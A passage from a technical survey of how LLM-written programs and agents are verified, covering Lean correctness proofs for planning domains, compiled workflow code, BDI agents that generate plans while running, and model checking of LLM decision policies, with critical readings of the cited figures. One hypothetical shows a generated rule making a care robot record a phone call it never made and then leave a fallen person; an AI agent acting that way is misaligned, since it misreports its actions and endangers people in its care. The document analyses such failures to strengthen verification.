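Lean can prove a statement about infinitely many instances because the proof can use induction. In the last stage of the Spanner program, for example, the man has arrived at the gate, and the claim is that the program tightens all n loose nuts if he carries at least n usable spanners.

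- If n = 0, there is nothing to do, so the claim holds.
- Suppose the claim holds for some n, and consider n + 1 loose nuts with at least n + 1 usable spanners. The program tightens one nut and uses up one spanner. This leaves n loose nuts and at least n usable spanners, and the program tightens those by assumption.

The first step proves the claim for 0, and the second extends it from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. The part of the generated program that handles the nuts has the same structure. It deals with the first item in a list and then calls itself on the rest. One of the automatically generated lemmas uses induction on the length of a plan to show that a plan whose actions are all possible leads from a valid state to a valid state.

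The complete proof must also show that the man reaches the gate having collected enough spanners. This requires further inductions because the number of locations is also unlimited.

A model checker cannot do this directly. Each Spanner instance is a finite transition system, so a model checker could verify the program for two nuts, then three, then four, but it would never finish. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) studies a version of this problem, in which a property must hold for every size or arrangement of a system. One solution is a cutoff, which *Computing Parameterized Invariants of Parameterized Petri Nets* (2021) describes as a bound established by hand. If correctness for systems with up to, say, five components implies correctness for all sizes, a model checker only has to check the small ones. But not every family of systems has a cutoff. *Parameterized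 Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards* (2014) notes that model checking infinite-state systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

Induction does not get around undecidability either, since someone still has to find the proof. In this study, that was the model's job.

### Twelve proofs and one failure

Stein and colleagues tried 13 of the 17 domains from the Python study and obtained a program with a complete proof for 12 of them. In the table, an exchange is one prompt to the model and its response, and the first attempt counts as an exchange. A declaration is a definition, lemma or theorem. The times cover both the program and the proof.

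| Domain | Versions of the program | Exchanges for the proof | Declarations the model wrote for the proof | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Hiking | 1 | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Ferry | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Delivery | 1 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Grippers | 2 | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Logistics | 1 | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | 1 | 4 | 17 | 27 |
| Miconic | 1 | 11 | 27 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | 2 | 24 | 42 | 30 |
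| Spanner | 1 | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Goldminer | 1 | 36 | 71 | 47 |
| Rovers | 1 | 45 | 66 | 54 |
| Transport | 1 | – | no proof | – |

The proofs were harder to produce than the programs and took most of the time. Every program solved the six small instances by its second version, which is not surprising because the model started from a reviewed strategy. The Spanner program took under four minutes and its proof about 46, even though the strategy can be stated in two sentences.

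Transport, in which vehicles of limited capacity deliver packages along roads, was the only domain whose program was not proved correct. The program solved every instance in the easy and medium test sets of a 2023 planning competition, and it may well be correct. The earlier analysis by hand doesn't settle this because it covered a different program, written in Python. The only evidence for the Lean program is therefore its test results, as was the case for the Python programs before anyone analyzed them by hand.

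By contrast, results improved in Rovers, a domain in which vehicles collect samples and images and send back the data. DeepSeek's best Python program in the earlier study solved only 60% of the test instances, while the new program provably solves every valid instance. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model or from the people who reviewed the strategy, since the later study did not test these separately.

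Stein and colleagues report how long their method took but not what it cost. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the price. It used the same language model to produce a different kind of Lean proof for 13 planning domains, at an average of $17.30 and about 70 minutes per domain. Each domain needs this work only once, after which the planner runs on new instances without the language model.

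### When an instance breaks the constraints

The theorem covers only instances that satisfy both ValidInit and ValidGoal. The program does not reject other instances, and the published Spanner code shows what can happen when it runs on one.

Stein and colleagues give an example with two nuts, two spanners and two locations between the shed and the gate. Suppose one spanner is missing. The man walks to the gate and tightens one nut, and then the plan ends, because the code moves on to the next nut without reporting an error when no usable spanner is left. Every action in the plan is possible, but the plan does not reach the goal. The program cannot detect this because it never reads the goal, which is always the same under the constraints.

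Now suppose both spanners are there but the links run both ways, as GPT-4 wrongly assumed in 2023. The program then fails, even though the extra links should make the task easier and the man can still walk straight to the gate, because it follows the first link it finds at each location. With the objects numbered as in the example, the man walks from the shed to the first location, then goes back and forth between the first and second until the program's limit of nine steps. He never reaches the gate, and the plan then has him tighten nuts that are somewhere else. The proof is still correct because it assumes that no location can be reached from itself, a constraint that two-way links violate.

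Pereira and colleagues guard against this by testing the assumptions of their proofs on every new task. In LeanPlan, the language model writes a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions remain. A search algorithm called A* uses it to decide which states to explore next. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* returns a shortest plan whenever it finds one. For Spanner, let L be the number of loose nuts, C the number of usable spanners the man carries and D the number of links between him and the gate. As long as some nut is loose and enough spanners are within reach, the heuristic is

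h = L + max(0, L − C) + D.

In the example with two nuts, this gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 at the start, which is the length of the shortest plan. The Lean proof shows that h is zero at the goal and that no single action lowers it by more than one. A plan that starts where h is 7 therefore needs at least seven actions.

The model chooses which assumptions its proof relies on, but they must hold for all the training tasks, which rules out assumptions that no task satisfies. Before each search, LeanPlan checks the assumptions on the new task and refuses the task if one fails. It refused 3 of 1,170 test tasks, all from a domain about moving water between tanks. A conventional planner found a plan for one of the three. The checks also exposed a mistake in a public benchmark, where a file listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could have moved onto the same tile.

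LeanPlan guarantees that any plan it returns is as short as possible, but its search may take too long to return one. With a limit of five minutes per task, it solved 72 of the 90 Spanner test tasks. The program from Stein and colleagues produces a plan for every valid instance without searching, though in its plans the man picks up every spanner on the way, including those he doesn't need.

The constraints are logical statements that Lean can reason about but can't directly run as a test. To use the program safely on unfamiliar instances, someone would have to write an executable version of the constraints or run VAL on every plan before carrying it out. VAL would reject both of the faulty Spanner plans. Neither precaution helps if the instance file is wrong, for example if it lists a spanner that somebody has taken away.

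## Workflow code written once, tested and then run without the model

The Lean proofs depend on an exact statement of what the program has to achieve, and planning domains come with most of one. Office work such as reading invoices or deciding insurance requests rarely does. For this kind of work, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, propose that a language model write the program, that tools test it, and that the tested program then handle every transaction. The lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company in this business. They define compiled AI by three properties:

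- The model runs once, when it generates the program, and not at each transaction.
- Ordinary code controls the workflow. If a step does call a model during operation, the call is bounded, which means that its trigger and the format of its answer are settled in advance.
- Every program passes checks of security, syntax, execution and accuracy before deployment.

A program without bounded calls uses a model only at design time. In a program with bounded calls, a model also affects the results of the deployed system, so the first property holds only for the code that controls the workflow. The model may also write a program more than once, because it tries again if the program fails a check. The project's code repository, XY-Corp's *Compiled AI*, allows up to five attempts.

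The user describes the workflow in a structured text file. For jobs such as database access, the system picks templates and modules that people have already tested. The model writes only the business logic, typically 20 to 50 lines.

### Four checks, none of them a proof

The security stage checks for known weaknesses, such as passwords left in the code, using static analysis, which examines code without running it. The syntax stage parses the program and checks its types and style. The execution stage runs the program on prepared inputs in an isolated environment. The accuracy stage compares the program's outputs with correct answers and requires a minimum score.

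Type checking comes closest to a proof because it covers more than the tested inputs, but it only detects errors such as text being used where a number belongs. The execution and accuracy stages cover only prepared inputs. The care robot's faulty tea rule would pass both unless a tester had included a fall and a request for tea in the same cycle. In the paper's own security tests, static analysis missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. Trooskens and colleagues list formal verification of the generated code as future work.

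The checks also have to apply to the version that goes into service. In the paper's pseudocode, when a program fails a stage, the model rewrites it and the new version moves on to the next stage. A program rewritten after failing the last stage, accuracy, would therefore go into service unchecked. This is probably a slip, since the repository's diagram shows rewritten code going back through the checks.

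### Break-even after 17 transactions

The first experiment used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a system can turn an English request into a call to the right function with the right parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the programs. Compiled AI completed 384 of the tasks, or 96%, and used no tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge for model use) at runtime. The other 16 programs were valid code that gave wrong answers, and the accuracy stage caught them.

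Trooskens and colleagues report that the programs that passed were 100% reliable. This is largely because the filter had already removed every program that gave a wrong answer. The result is little help in predicting how the programs would handle requests whose answers nobody has written down.

Generating a program costs tokens at the start and saves them later. Let G be the tokens needed to generate it, R the tokens that a direct model call uses per transaction, and r the tokens that the compiled program uses per transaction. The two approaches cost the same after

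n* = G / (R − r)

transactions. Here G was 9,600, R was 552 and r was 0, so n* = 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4, and the program is cheaper from the 18th transaction on. After 1,000 transactions, direct calls have used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many. The program is also faster, at 4.5 milliseconds per transaction against two seconds.

The repository gives a shorter formula without r, which is correct only if the program never calls a model. If the program made one bounded call of 500 tokens per transaction, the break-even point would move to 9,600 / 52, or about 185 transactions. If its calls used as many tokens as the direct ones, it would never break even.

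The formula also assumes that the workflow doesn't change. An insurer that changed its rules every ten transactions and paid for a new program each time would do better with direct calls. The formula also leaves out the time people spend writing the specification and collecting correct answers for the accuracy stage.

### Invoices with and without a model

Function calls have clear inputs and one right answer. To test messier work, Trooskens and colleagues used 5,680 invoices and similar documents from a public collection. The systems had to extract key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, and each line of the bill. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) sorts the collection's 6,680 annotated documents into 1,152 layouts. LangChain and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents around a model.

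| Approach | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled code with fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Compiled code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s (median) |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% | 6.2 s |
| AutoGen | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 s |

Removing the model lowered the score on the key fields by about 60 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the gap as 80 points, but that is the score of the better systems.) The patterns scored lowest on amounts of money (9.2%) and customer names (10.1%). A pattern that picks out the number after the word "Total" can fail when another supplier writes "Amount due" or prints the number in a different column.

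Some of this loss probably comes from applying one set of patterns to so many layouts. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a separate program for each bank's statement layout, using one sample and an administrator's corrections. The program then processes all later statements from that bank without a model until the layout changes. The paper gives no accuracy figures, but the approach suits a business that receives the same form hundreds of times. The invoice collection averages fewer than six documents per layout, so most of these programs would be discarded long before their 18th run, though the exact threshold would differ because an invoice takes more tokens to read than a short request.

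Bounded calls brought accuracy on the key fields back to 80.0%, the same as direct calls. Accuracy on the lines of the bill was six points higher than with direct calls, possibly because the compiled code checks the format of each answer and calls the model again if it is invalid. About a tenth of the documents needed these retries, which raised the mean time to 10.3 seconds, and the slowest document took three minutes. Trooskens and colleagues give no token counts for this experiment, so its break-even point is unknown.

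### What a bounded call can still get wrong

The paper's example of a bounded call is a program that decides whether an insurer will pay for a GLP-1 drug, which treats diabetes and obesity. The model reads the patient's chart and returns four values: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar measurement, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments have failed. Ordinary code then approves the request if the patient has diabetes, or if the BMI is at least 30 and earlier treatments have failed. Otherwise it denies the request.

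The guarantee covers only the recorded values, as with the care robot whose model could only report beliefs from a fixed list. Anyone who reads the rule can confirm that the code never approves a request when the model has recorded "no diabetes" and a BMI below 30. But if the chart mentions that the patient's mother has diabetes and the model records this as the patient's own diagnosis, the format check will accept the answer because its format is correct, and the code will approve the request and give the diagnosis as the reason.

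A range check can catch some of these errors if it tests the right value. The specification in the example requires a BMI between 10 and 100, but the printed workflow code tests the blood sugar measurement, which does not affect the decision. Unless the extraction step tests the BMI, a misplaced decimal point that turns 28.5 into 285 could get a request approved.

### Predictable and wrong

Trooskens and colleagues measure determinism by giving a system the same input 1,000 times and computing the entropy of the outputs,

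H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of runs that produced output i. If all the outputs are identical, one share is 1 and H is 0. The compiled programs scored 0, whereas direct model calls were reproducible only 95% of the time. But a program that always mistakes the subtotal for the total also scores 0. The fixed patterns in the invoice experiment had no model to introduce variation, and they got four out of five key fields wrong.

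Identical outputs are unnecessary for many purposes. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that a difference between two runs matters only if it affects later steps. For example, two programs with different code may meet the same requirement.

An error in deterministic code recurs every time the same situation does. If the insurance program had the wrong BMI limit, it would wrongly refuse every patient between that limit and the correct one, whereas a model that read the policy again for each patient might refuse only some of them. But the engineer can trace all these refusals to one line, correct it and rerun the affected cases.

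A program can also become wrong without anyone changing it. Pawlak and colleagues give the example of a stored program that adds up the cost of the damage each wildlife species has done to aircraft. If the data supplier starts reporting costs in thousands of dollars, the column keeps its name, the program keeps running, and its totals are plausible but wrong. A renamed column would do less harm because the program would stop with an error.

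*AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) measures how common such silent errors can become. The system records a model's decisions on support tickets and derives a small program from them. A guard compares the wording of each new ticket with earlier ones and sends unfamiliar tickets back to the model. The test stream had 300 tickets, with new categories added at three points. When the guard was set too loosely, 48.9% of the program's answers were wrong, and nothing signalled an error.

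### A fixed workflow with the model inside its steps

In compiled AI the model writes the workflow, whereas in *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) an expert writes it and may start from a model's draft. This code determines the order of the steps and every branch, and it calls the model only within some steps, for example to interpret an error log.

Such a workflow can call the model at only a few steps, though Trooskens and colleagues object that this approach keeps the model in every step's decision. One workflow at Alibaba, where Qiu and colleagues work, diagnoses Java programs that run out of memory. It calls the model only twice, to suggest a cause and a remedy, and an engineer reviews the result. The diagnosis requires a copy of the program's memory, and taking it briefly freezes the program. The workflow therefore does not take a copy until the machine has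 stopped serving users, and nothing the model writes can override this guard. Before Alibaba added the guard, about six copies per quarter were taken on machines still in use. Afterwards there were none.

The code enforces only the rules written into it. Qiu and colleagues also tested their approach on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans trips. Their code keeps a list of the restaurants already used and offers the model only the others, so no plan repeated a restaurant. A conventional agent that chose each step itself repeated restaurants 156 times in 1,000 tasks. But the code did not explicitly check the traveller's requirements, such as a maximum budget. Its plans had 336 violations of these requirements, compared with 265 for ATLAS, a Google system of several cooperating agents.

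Qiu and colleagues report that 35.56% of their plans met every constraint, against 18% for ATLAS, on 1,000 test requests. However, no whole number of plans out of 1,000, or out of 3,000 over three runs, gives 35.56%. The figure matches 64 out of 180, and the benchmark has a separate validation set of exactly 180 requests, so the two systems may have planned different trips. They also count only 11 violations of commonsense rules, although by their own figures about 46% of the plans broke at least one. In a smaller but more informative comparison on 100 requests, ATLAS had the workflow's rules in its prompt and still scored 24.5 against the workflow's 37.2, which suggests that enforcing rules in code helps beyond stating them in a prompt.

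### How much work fits a fixed program

Some tasks cannot be programmed in advance because their steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find an email from one's boss and do whatever it says. By contrast, putting the best-rated headphones under $200 in a shopping cart needs no model at runtime, and summarising product reviews needs only a bounded call. An earlier analysis cited in the paper found that 81% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, need no model at runtime, 19% need a bounded call, and none depend on instructions found along the way. But benchmark tasks need checkable results, so WebArena may contain fewer open-ended requests than real users make.

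*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) reports figures less favourable to fixed code, from a Microsoft system that handles faults in a cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault. After at least ten successful runs, the system can turn the agent's method into a fixed workflow with bounded model calls. After at least 50 more, and a human review, it can remove the model altogether. Eight months after launch, 45% of runs used no model, 30% used bounded calls and 25% still needed the agent. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%.

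Malik's system can also bring the model back. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, a workflow without a model could no longer read the output and failed. The system returned to a version with bounded model calls, which could interpret the new format, and removed the model again after a series of clean runs. The system could respond because the failure was visible. If the update had only changed a unit of measurement, the workflow might have continued with the wrong numbers.

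## BDI agents that generate new plans while running

Like a fixed workflow, a conventional BDI agent handles only the cases its designers anticipated. If no rule in its plan library fits a goal, the agent drops the goal. Agent languages have often relied on predefined plans, partly because automated planners need more computation (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2013, *Planning in BDI agents*).

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (ECAI 2025), Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues use a language model to write missing plans while the agent is running, because programmers cannot anticipate every situation. A classical planner could also write these plans, but it needs a formal description of when each action is possible and what it changes. Such descriptions take a lot of work to write and are often unavailable for environments that change quickly. A language model can instead work from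 the ordinary meaning of names such as `reach(home)` and `move(north)`.

### How the agent gets a plan

The researchers call their mechanism a plan generation procedure and built a prototype in JaKtA, a BDI language embedded in the programming language Kotlin. Given a goal, the procedure assembles a prompt from the agent's current beliefs and the goals, beliefs and actions it knows, along with the programmer's explanations of them in English. It then parses the model's reply into plan rules and adds them to the library. At least one rule must handle the goal, and the new rules are subject to four constraints:

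1. No two of them have both the same event and the same condition.
2. They should use goals and beliefs that the agent already knows, where these help.
3. They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
4. They must not use actions that the agent doesn't know.

A programmer can request a plan by putting the action `generate_plan` in an existing rule. The agent also starts generating a plan by itself whenever it has no applicable plan for an event. Because a model may take several seconds to reply, Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so the agent can carry on with everything else.

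### Three plans and a missing fourth

In their main example, a robot on a grid has the goal `reach(home)` and no plan for it. It perceives only its own cell and the eight around it, and home is not among them. Ciatto and colleagues give three rules that a good reply might contain, shown here with shorter variable names:

1. `+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).`
2. `+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D) <- move(D).`
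3. `+!reach(X) : ~there_is(X, _) <- ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).`

X stands for any object, so the rules also work for goals other than home. If the object is in the robot's own cell, there is nothing left to do. If it is in a neighbouring cell, the robot moves there. Otherwise the robot picks a random free direction, moves one cell and tries again.

The third rule relies on `random_free_dir`, a subgoal that the model has just invented and for which the agent has no plan. Before executing the rule, the agent therefore calls the model again and gets a fourth:

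4. `+?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & D \= here.`

Ciatto and colleagues say that the agent now has all the plans it needs, but the robot can still fail to achieve its goal. The fourth rule accepts any direction that the robot believes is free and doesn't require a random choice, so an interpreter might always return the first match. Suppose that `free(north)` always comes first, the grid is five cells by five with no obstacles, and home is in a southern corner. A robot that starts in the middle goes north to the edge. Whenever it then moves south, it goes north again on the next step. It therefore never leaves the top two rows and never sees home, even though the rules meet all four constraints.

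Even a random choice would not guarantee success on every trace. The robot would almost certainly get home eventually, but in some infinite runs it keeps choosing the wrong direction. A model checker would report one of these runs unless someone added a fairness assumption, as with the robot at the automatic door.

### How often the plans worked

Ciatto and colleagues tested the automatic version on this task with four language models, running each five times. They also wrote a reference solution of three rules. The numbers of rules and mistakes in the table are averages per run.

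| Model | Rules written | Rules using variables | Invented goals | Invented beliefs | Misused known goals or beliefs | Runs that reached home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Reference | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

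The robot got home in 11 of the 20 runs. Each model had only five runs, Claude and DeepSeek differed by just one success, and newer models would probably do better. The table also shows that a model could write well-formed rules and still fail. Gemini wrote only general rules and misused nothing, but it failed in four of its five runs. GPT-4.1 succeeded in every run, although it misused a known goal once per run on average. Another language model scored the plans' similarity to the reference solution, giving GPT-4.1's plans 0.60 out of 1 and those of the other three models less than 0.50.

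*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Battistini, 2025), a master's thesis on the same system, describes a larger experiment with 360 runs and some different models. Without English explanations of the goals, beliefs and actions, only Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, in 7% of its runs. With explanations and some extra advice about the environment, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both succeeded in 80% of their runs, Claude in 66% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11%. So the programmer no longer has to foresee every situation, but still has to describe the domain well enough for the model to handle unforeseen ones.

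Successful runs could also be very slow. The reference solution took 33 steps on average. In successful runs, DeepSeek's plans took 38 steps and GPT-4.1's took 1,033. A requirement that the robot eventually get home would not distinguish between them.

The agent called the model more than once in only eight runs, and it did not reach home in any of them. Eight runs are little evidence, but they do not support the idea that an agent can build up plans through repeated calls, as it does in the example with the fourth rule.

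### What the constraints leave unchecked

The faulty tea rule that the care robot received after deployment, `+!next : tea <- leave_room`, satisfies all four constraints. It uses a known belief and a known action, and no other rule has the same condition. It still makes the robot leave a fallen person without phoning.

The first constraint prevents exact duplicates among the new rules, but two different conditions can hold at the same time, as they do when `fallen` and `tea` arrive together. The constraint also applies only to rules generated together, not to the rest of the library. In Battistini's implementation, a new rule overwrites any existing rule with the same event and condition. The model may return rules for events other than the one it was asked about, so a request for one plan could replace a checked rule for another event.

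The second constraint encourages the model to use familiar goals and beliefs, but the misuse figures show that it doesn't always use them correctly. The third lets the model break a task into parts, but a new rule may then depend on a subgoal that has no plan yet, or on an invented belief that no sensor supplies.

The fourth constraint keeps the model from relying on abilities the agent doesn't have. It does not restrict the order of the actions, how often the agent repeats them or what they lead to. In one of DeepSeek's replies in the thesis, the robot executes `stop()` when it gets home. The prompt listed this action and explained that it stops the agent. Stopping is harmless when the experiment ends there, but a care robot that switched itself off after delivering tea would no longer detect falls.

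Changes to beliefs do not count as actions at all, and the reply format allows the model to add and remove beliefs. Suppose the model writes this rule for the care robot:

`+!next : fallen & ~called <- +called.`

The generated rule has the same event and condition as the rule for phoning, so it would overwrite that rule. After a fall, the robot would record a call that it never made, and in the next cycle it would leave the room. Checking the original formula would not reveal the mistake, just as it would not when a model wrongly reports `called` as a belief. To catch it, the engineer would have to write the requirement about the phoning action itself, or forbid generated rules from changing `called`.

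Battistini acknowledges that the system has no verification mechanism. The system monitors the steps of a generated plan and removes the plan from the library if a step fails, but by then the agent has already carried out part of the plan. A harmful plan stays in the library if all its steps succeed. Ciatto and colleagues leave runtime validation and verification to future work.

### Repairing plans in agents that can be verified

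The obvious remedy is to check the enlarged library before the agent may use the new plan. Before language models could write plans, researchers working with Gwendolen, the language that AJPF can check, proposed something similar in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, 2019). Their example is a Mars rover that can no longer use one of its routes. The rover works during the day and goes offline at night to save energy. While offline, it replaces the affected plans and runs a model checker on the result before returning to service.

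Their method relies on capabilities, which are actions with explicit conditions and effects. For a move from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2, for example:

{at(1)} move(1, 2) {¬at(1), at(2)}

A plan is valid if each action's condition holds when the agent reaches that action, assuming that only the plan changes the world. A replacement is acceptable if the new sequence is valid and still achieves the plan's intended result from the same starting conditions. When the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 was blocked, a classical planner found a detour through waypoint 3 and inserted it into all three of the rover's missions. In one mission, the rover starts at waypoint 3 and goes to waypoint 1, so it now has to go straight back to waypoint 3 to reach waypoint 2.

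The definition covers where the rover ends up but not what happens on the way. If a safety property forbids the rover to enter waypoint 3 while carrying a sample, the detour could violate it and still count as an acceptable replacement. This is why the model checker comes afterwards, but Cardoso and colleagues tested only the replacement in the published experiment and did not run the model checker.

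*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) likewise assumes that a changed agent must be verified again to preserve its safety properties. It suggests that a full recheck may be unnecessary if the replacement achieves some or all of what the failed action was supposed to achieve, and sets out to find when this is the case. A later paper, *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues), shows that matching the intended effects is not enough, because a replacement can have additional effects that prevent a later action. For example, a new way of collecting a rock might leave the rover's arm extended when the next action requires it to be folded.

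The agent in that paper keeps a log of its actions. If an action fails too often, the agent revises its description of the action and uses a planner to find a repair, which it applies immediately. In the test, the action meant to move the robot from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 had started taking it to waypoint 2 instead. The agent found a repair in 3 of 10 runs when each additional route had a 10% chance of being available, and in at least 9 of 10 when the chance was 50% or more.

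These repairs come from a planner that uses formal action descriptions, which Ciatto and colleagues wanted to avoid writing. AJPF can check many safety properties without these descriptions because it allows any perception to follow any action. But it cannot prove that a robot gets home unless someone specifies what `move` does. So although a language model can write a plan without action descriptions, proving that the plan reaches its goal requires them.

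### How long a new plan would have to wait

In Battistini's experiment, the model took an average of 1.5 seconds to reply, and at most 6.1 seconds. The AJPF checks described earlier took from under half a minute per formula for the ethical aircraft to nine hours for the rubbish-collecting robots. The cruise control check took 12 minutes, almost 500 times as long as an average reply. These checks covered whole programs, and some ran on computers that are now 15 years old. Nobody has published times for rechecking a plan library after a language model has added to it. Based on the aircraft's time per formula, checking several properties of even a very small agent may take a minute or two.

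*Adaptive Cognitive Agents* describes AJPF as typically very slow and concludes that rechecking suits agents with idle periods but may not be feasible where repairs have to be quick. A resident can probably wait 12 minutes while the care robot learns to fetch tea, but not while it learns how to respond to smoke in the kitchen. For emergencies, the robot needs a fallback plan, such as phoning for help, that someone has written and checked in advance.

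If the agent uses a new plan at once, the old proof covers the run only up to the plan's first step. If it holds the plan back, it keeps using the old library and the proof still applies. The care robot can keep watching for falls while the checker examines the tea rule, provided the original check allowed for a goal that waits. If the checker finds a violation, the model can use the counterexample to revise the rule while the robot continues with its old plans. Holding plans back works less well when the model generates them piece by piece, because the checker cannot verify the third rule of the `reach(home)` example until the fourth exists. The system should therefore collect rules for all the subgoals and then check them together. It should also limit how long it spends generating them, since one of Battistini's runs called the model nine times.

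A check normally starts from the agent's initial state, but a running agent receives new rules partway through a run. This makes no difference if the new rules only add to the old ones and the checker explores every applicable rule. Everything the agent did with the old library was also possible with the new one, so the checker has covered the combined run. But if a new rule replaces an old one, the agent may be in a state that the new library could never have produced, such as halfway along a route that its plans no longer use. The checker then has to start from the agent's current state, or the agent has to restart from a state the checker has covered.

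Checking in advance would avoid the wait. Stringer and colleagues suggest verifying plans with gaps, each standing for up to a fixed number of actions with unspecified effects. If the property holds whatever those actions do, the agent can later fill the gap with any sequence up to that length without another check. This makes the search much larger. If each action could change any of eight beliefs, there would be 256 possible outcomes per action and almost 17 million for a sequence of three. The engineer would also have to write fallback plans for outcomes that can never occur.

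Such a check would fail immediately for the care robot because one of the unspecified actions might be to leave the room. It could succeed if the gap allowed only harmless additions, such as the news rule, but a rule for fetching tea would still have to wait for a checker.

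## Model checking a language model that chooses every action

In the agents described so far, rules or code that people could check decided at least part of what happened next. In other agents, a language model chooses every action. At each step, a small program describes the situation to the model and carries out the action named in the reply. These agents have no plan library to check, and nobody can read the model's billions of parameters as rules. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, verify such an agent by querying the model in every situation the agent can reach.

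### From a state to an action

They represent the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), roughly a transition system with probabilities, defined as a tuple (S, s₀, Act, Tr, rew, AP, L). S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state and Act a finite set of actions. For each state and each action available there, Tr gives the probability of every possible next state. L attaches labels from the set AP to states, such as "water", so that a specification can refer to them. rew assigns rewards, which are used here only to train the comparison agents.

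A decision policy is a function π from states to actions. Here it has three parts:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The encoder I turns the state s into a prompt, the language model f maps the prompt to a reply, and the parser O extracts an action from the reply. If the reply contains no valid action, the parser returns a default action or raises an error. A verification result applies to all three parts together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs a new check.

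One of the three test tasks is Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of cells numbered row by row from 0 to 15. The agent starts in cell 0 and has to reach a frisbee in cell 15 without falling through the holes in cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. It can try to go up, down, left or right, but the ice is slippery, so a move succeeds only a third of the time. Otherwise the agent slides to one side or the other with equal probability. The edge of the grid blocks any move that would leave it. The prompt contains these rules and the number of the current cell, followed by a request for the name of an action.

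### Querying the model state by state

The algorithm queries the model in the initial state and adds every state to which the chosen action could lead. It then does the same in each new state and stops when no new ones appear. Suppose the model always answers "UP":

1. In cell 0, the edge blocks both the move up and a slide to the left, so the agent either stays there or slides right to cell 1.
2. From cell 1, it stays or slides to cell 0 or cell 2.
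3. From cell 2, it stays or slides to cell 1 or cell 3.
4. From cell 3, it stays or slides back to cell 2. There are no new cells, so the algorithm stops.

The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, which is an MDP with only one action left in each state. This one has four states and 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 transitions. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then computes the exact probability of the event given in the specification. Here it computes P(F water), the probability that the agent eventually falls into the water, which is 0 because the chain contains no hole.

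Gross and colleagues report exactly these figures for Mistral 7B, and only the policy of always going up produces them on this grid. Under that policy, the agent slides back and forth along the top row forever. It never falls in, but it also never reaches the frisbee, because the safety property does not require reaching it.

### Five models and three tasks

The researchers tested five open models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a stock trader must not go bankrupt. The last row of the table is for agents trained on each task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. All the numbers are probabilities of failure, so lower is better.

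| Decision policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timeout |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On the ice, four of the five models did hardly better than an agent that picks directions at random, which would fall in with a probability of about 0.99. The trained agent does as well as any agent that tries to reach the frisbee can, because the highest possible probability of getting there on this grid is 14/17, which leaves a risk of 3/17, or 0.18.

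Several of the zeros are less impressive than they look. The taxi prompt offers the model only the four directions, although the task also has actions for picking up and dropping passengers, so a model that follows the prompt can at best keep an empty taxi fuelled. DeepSeek's model gave two invalid answers in a chain of only six states, so the parser's default action may partly explain its zero. In the stock market task, a trader can avoid bankruptcy by never buying anything. The published results also list a 0 for DeepSeek on this task, but they record that the check timed out after five hours, so it established nothing.

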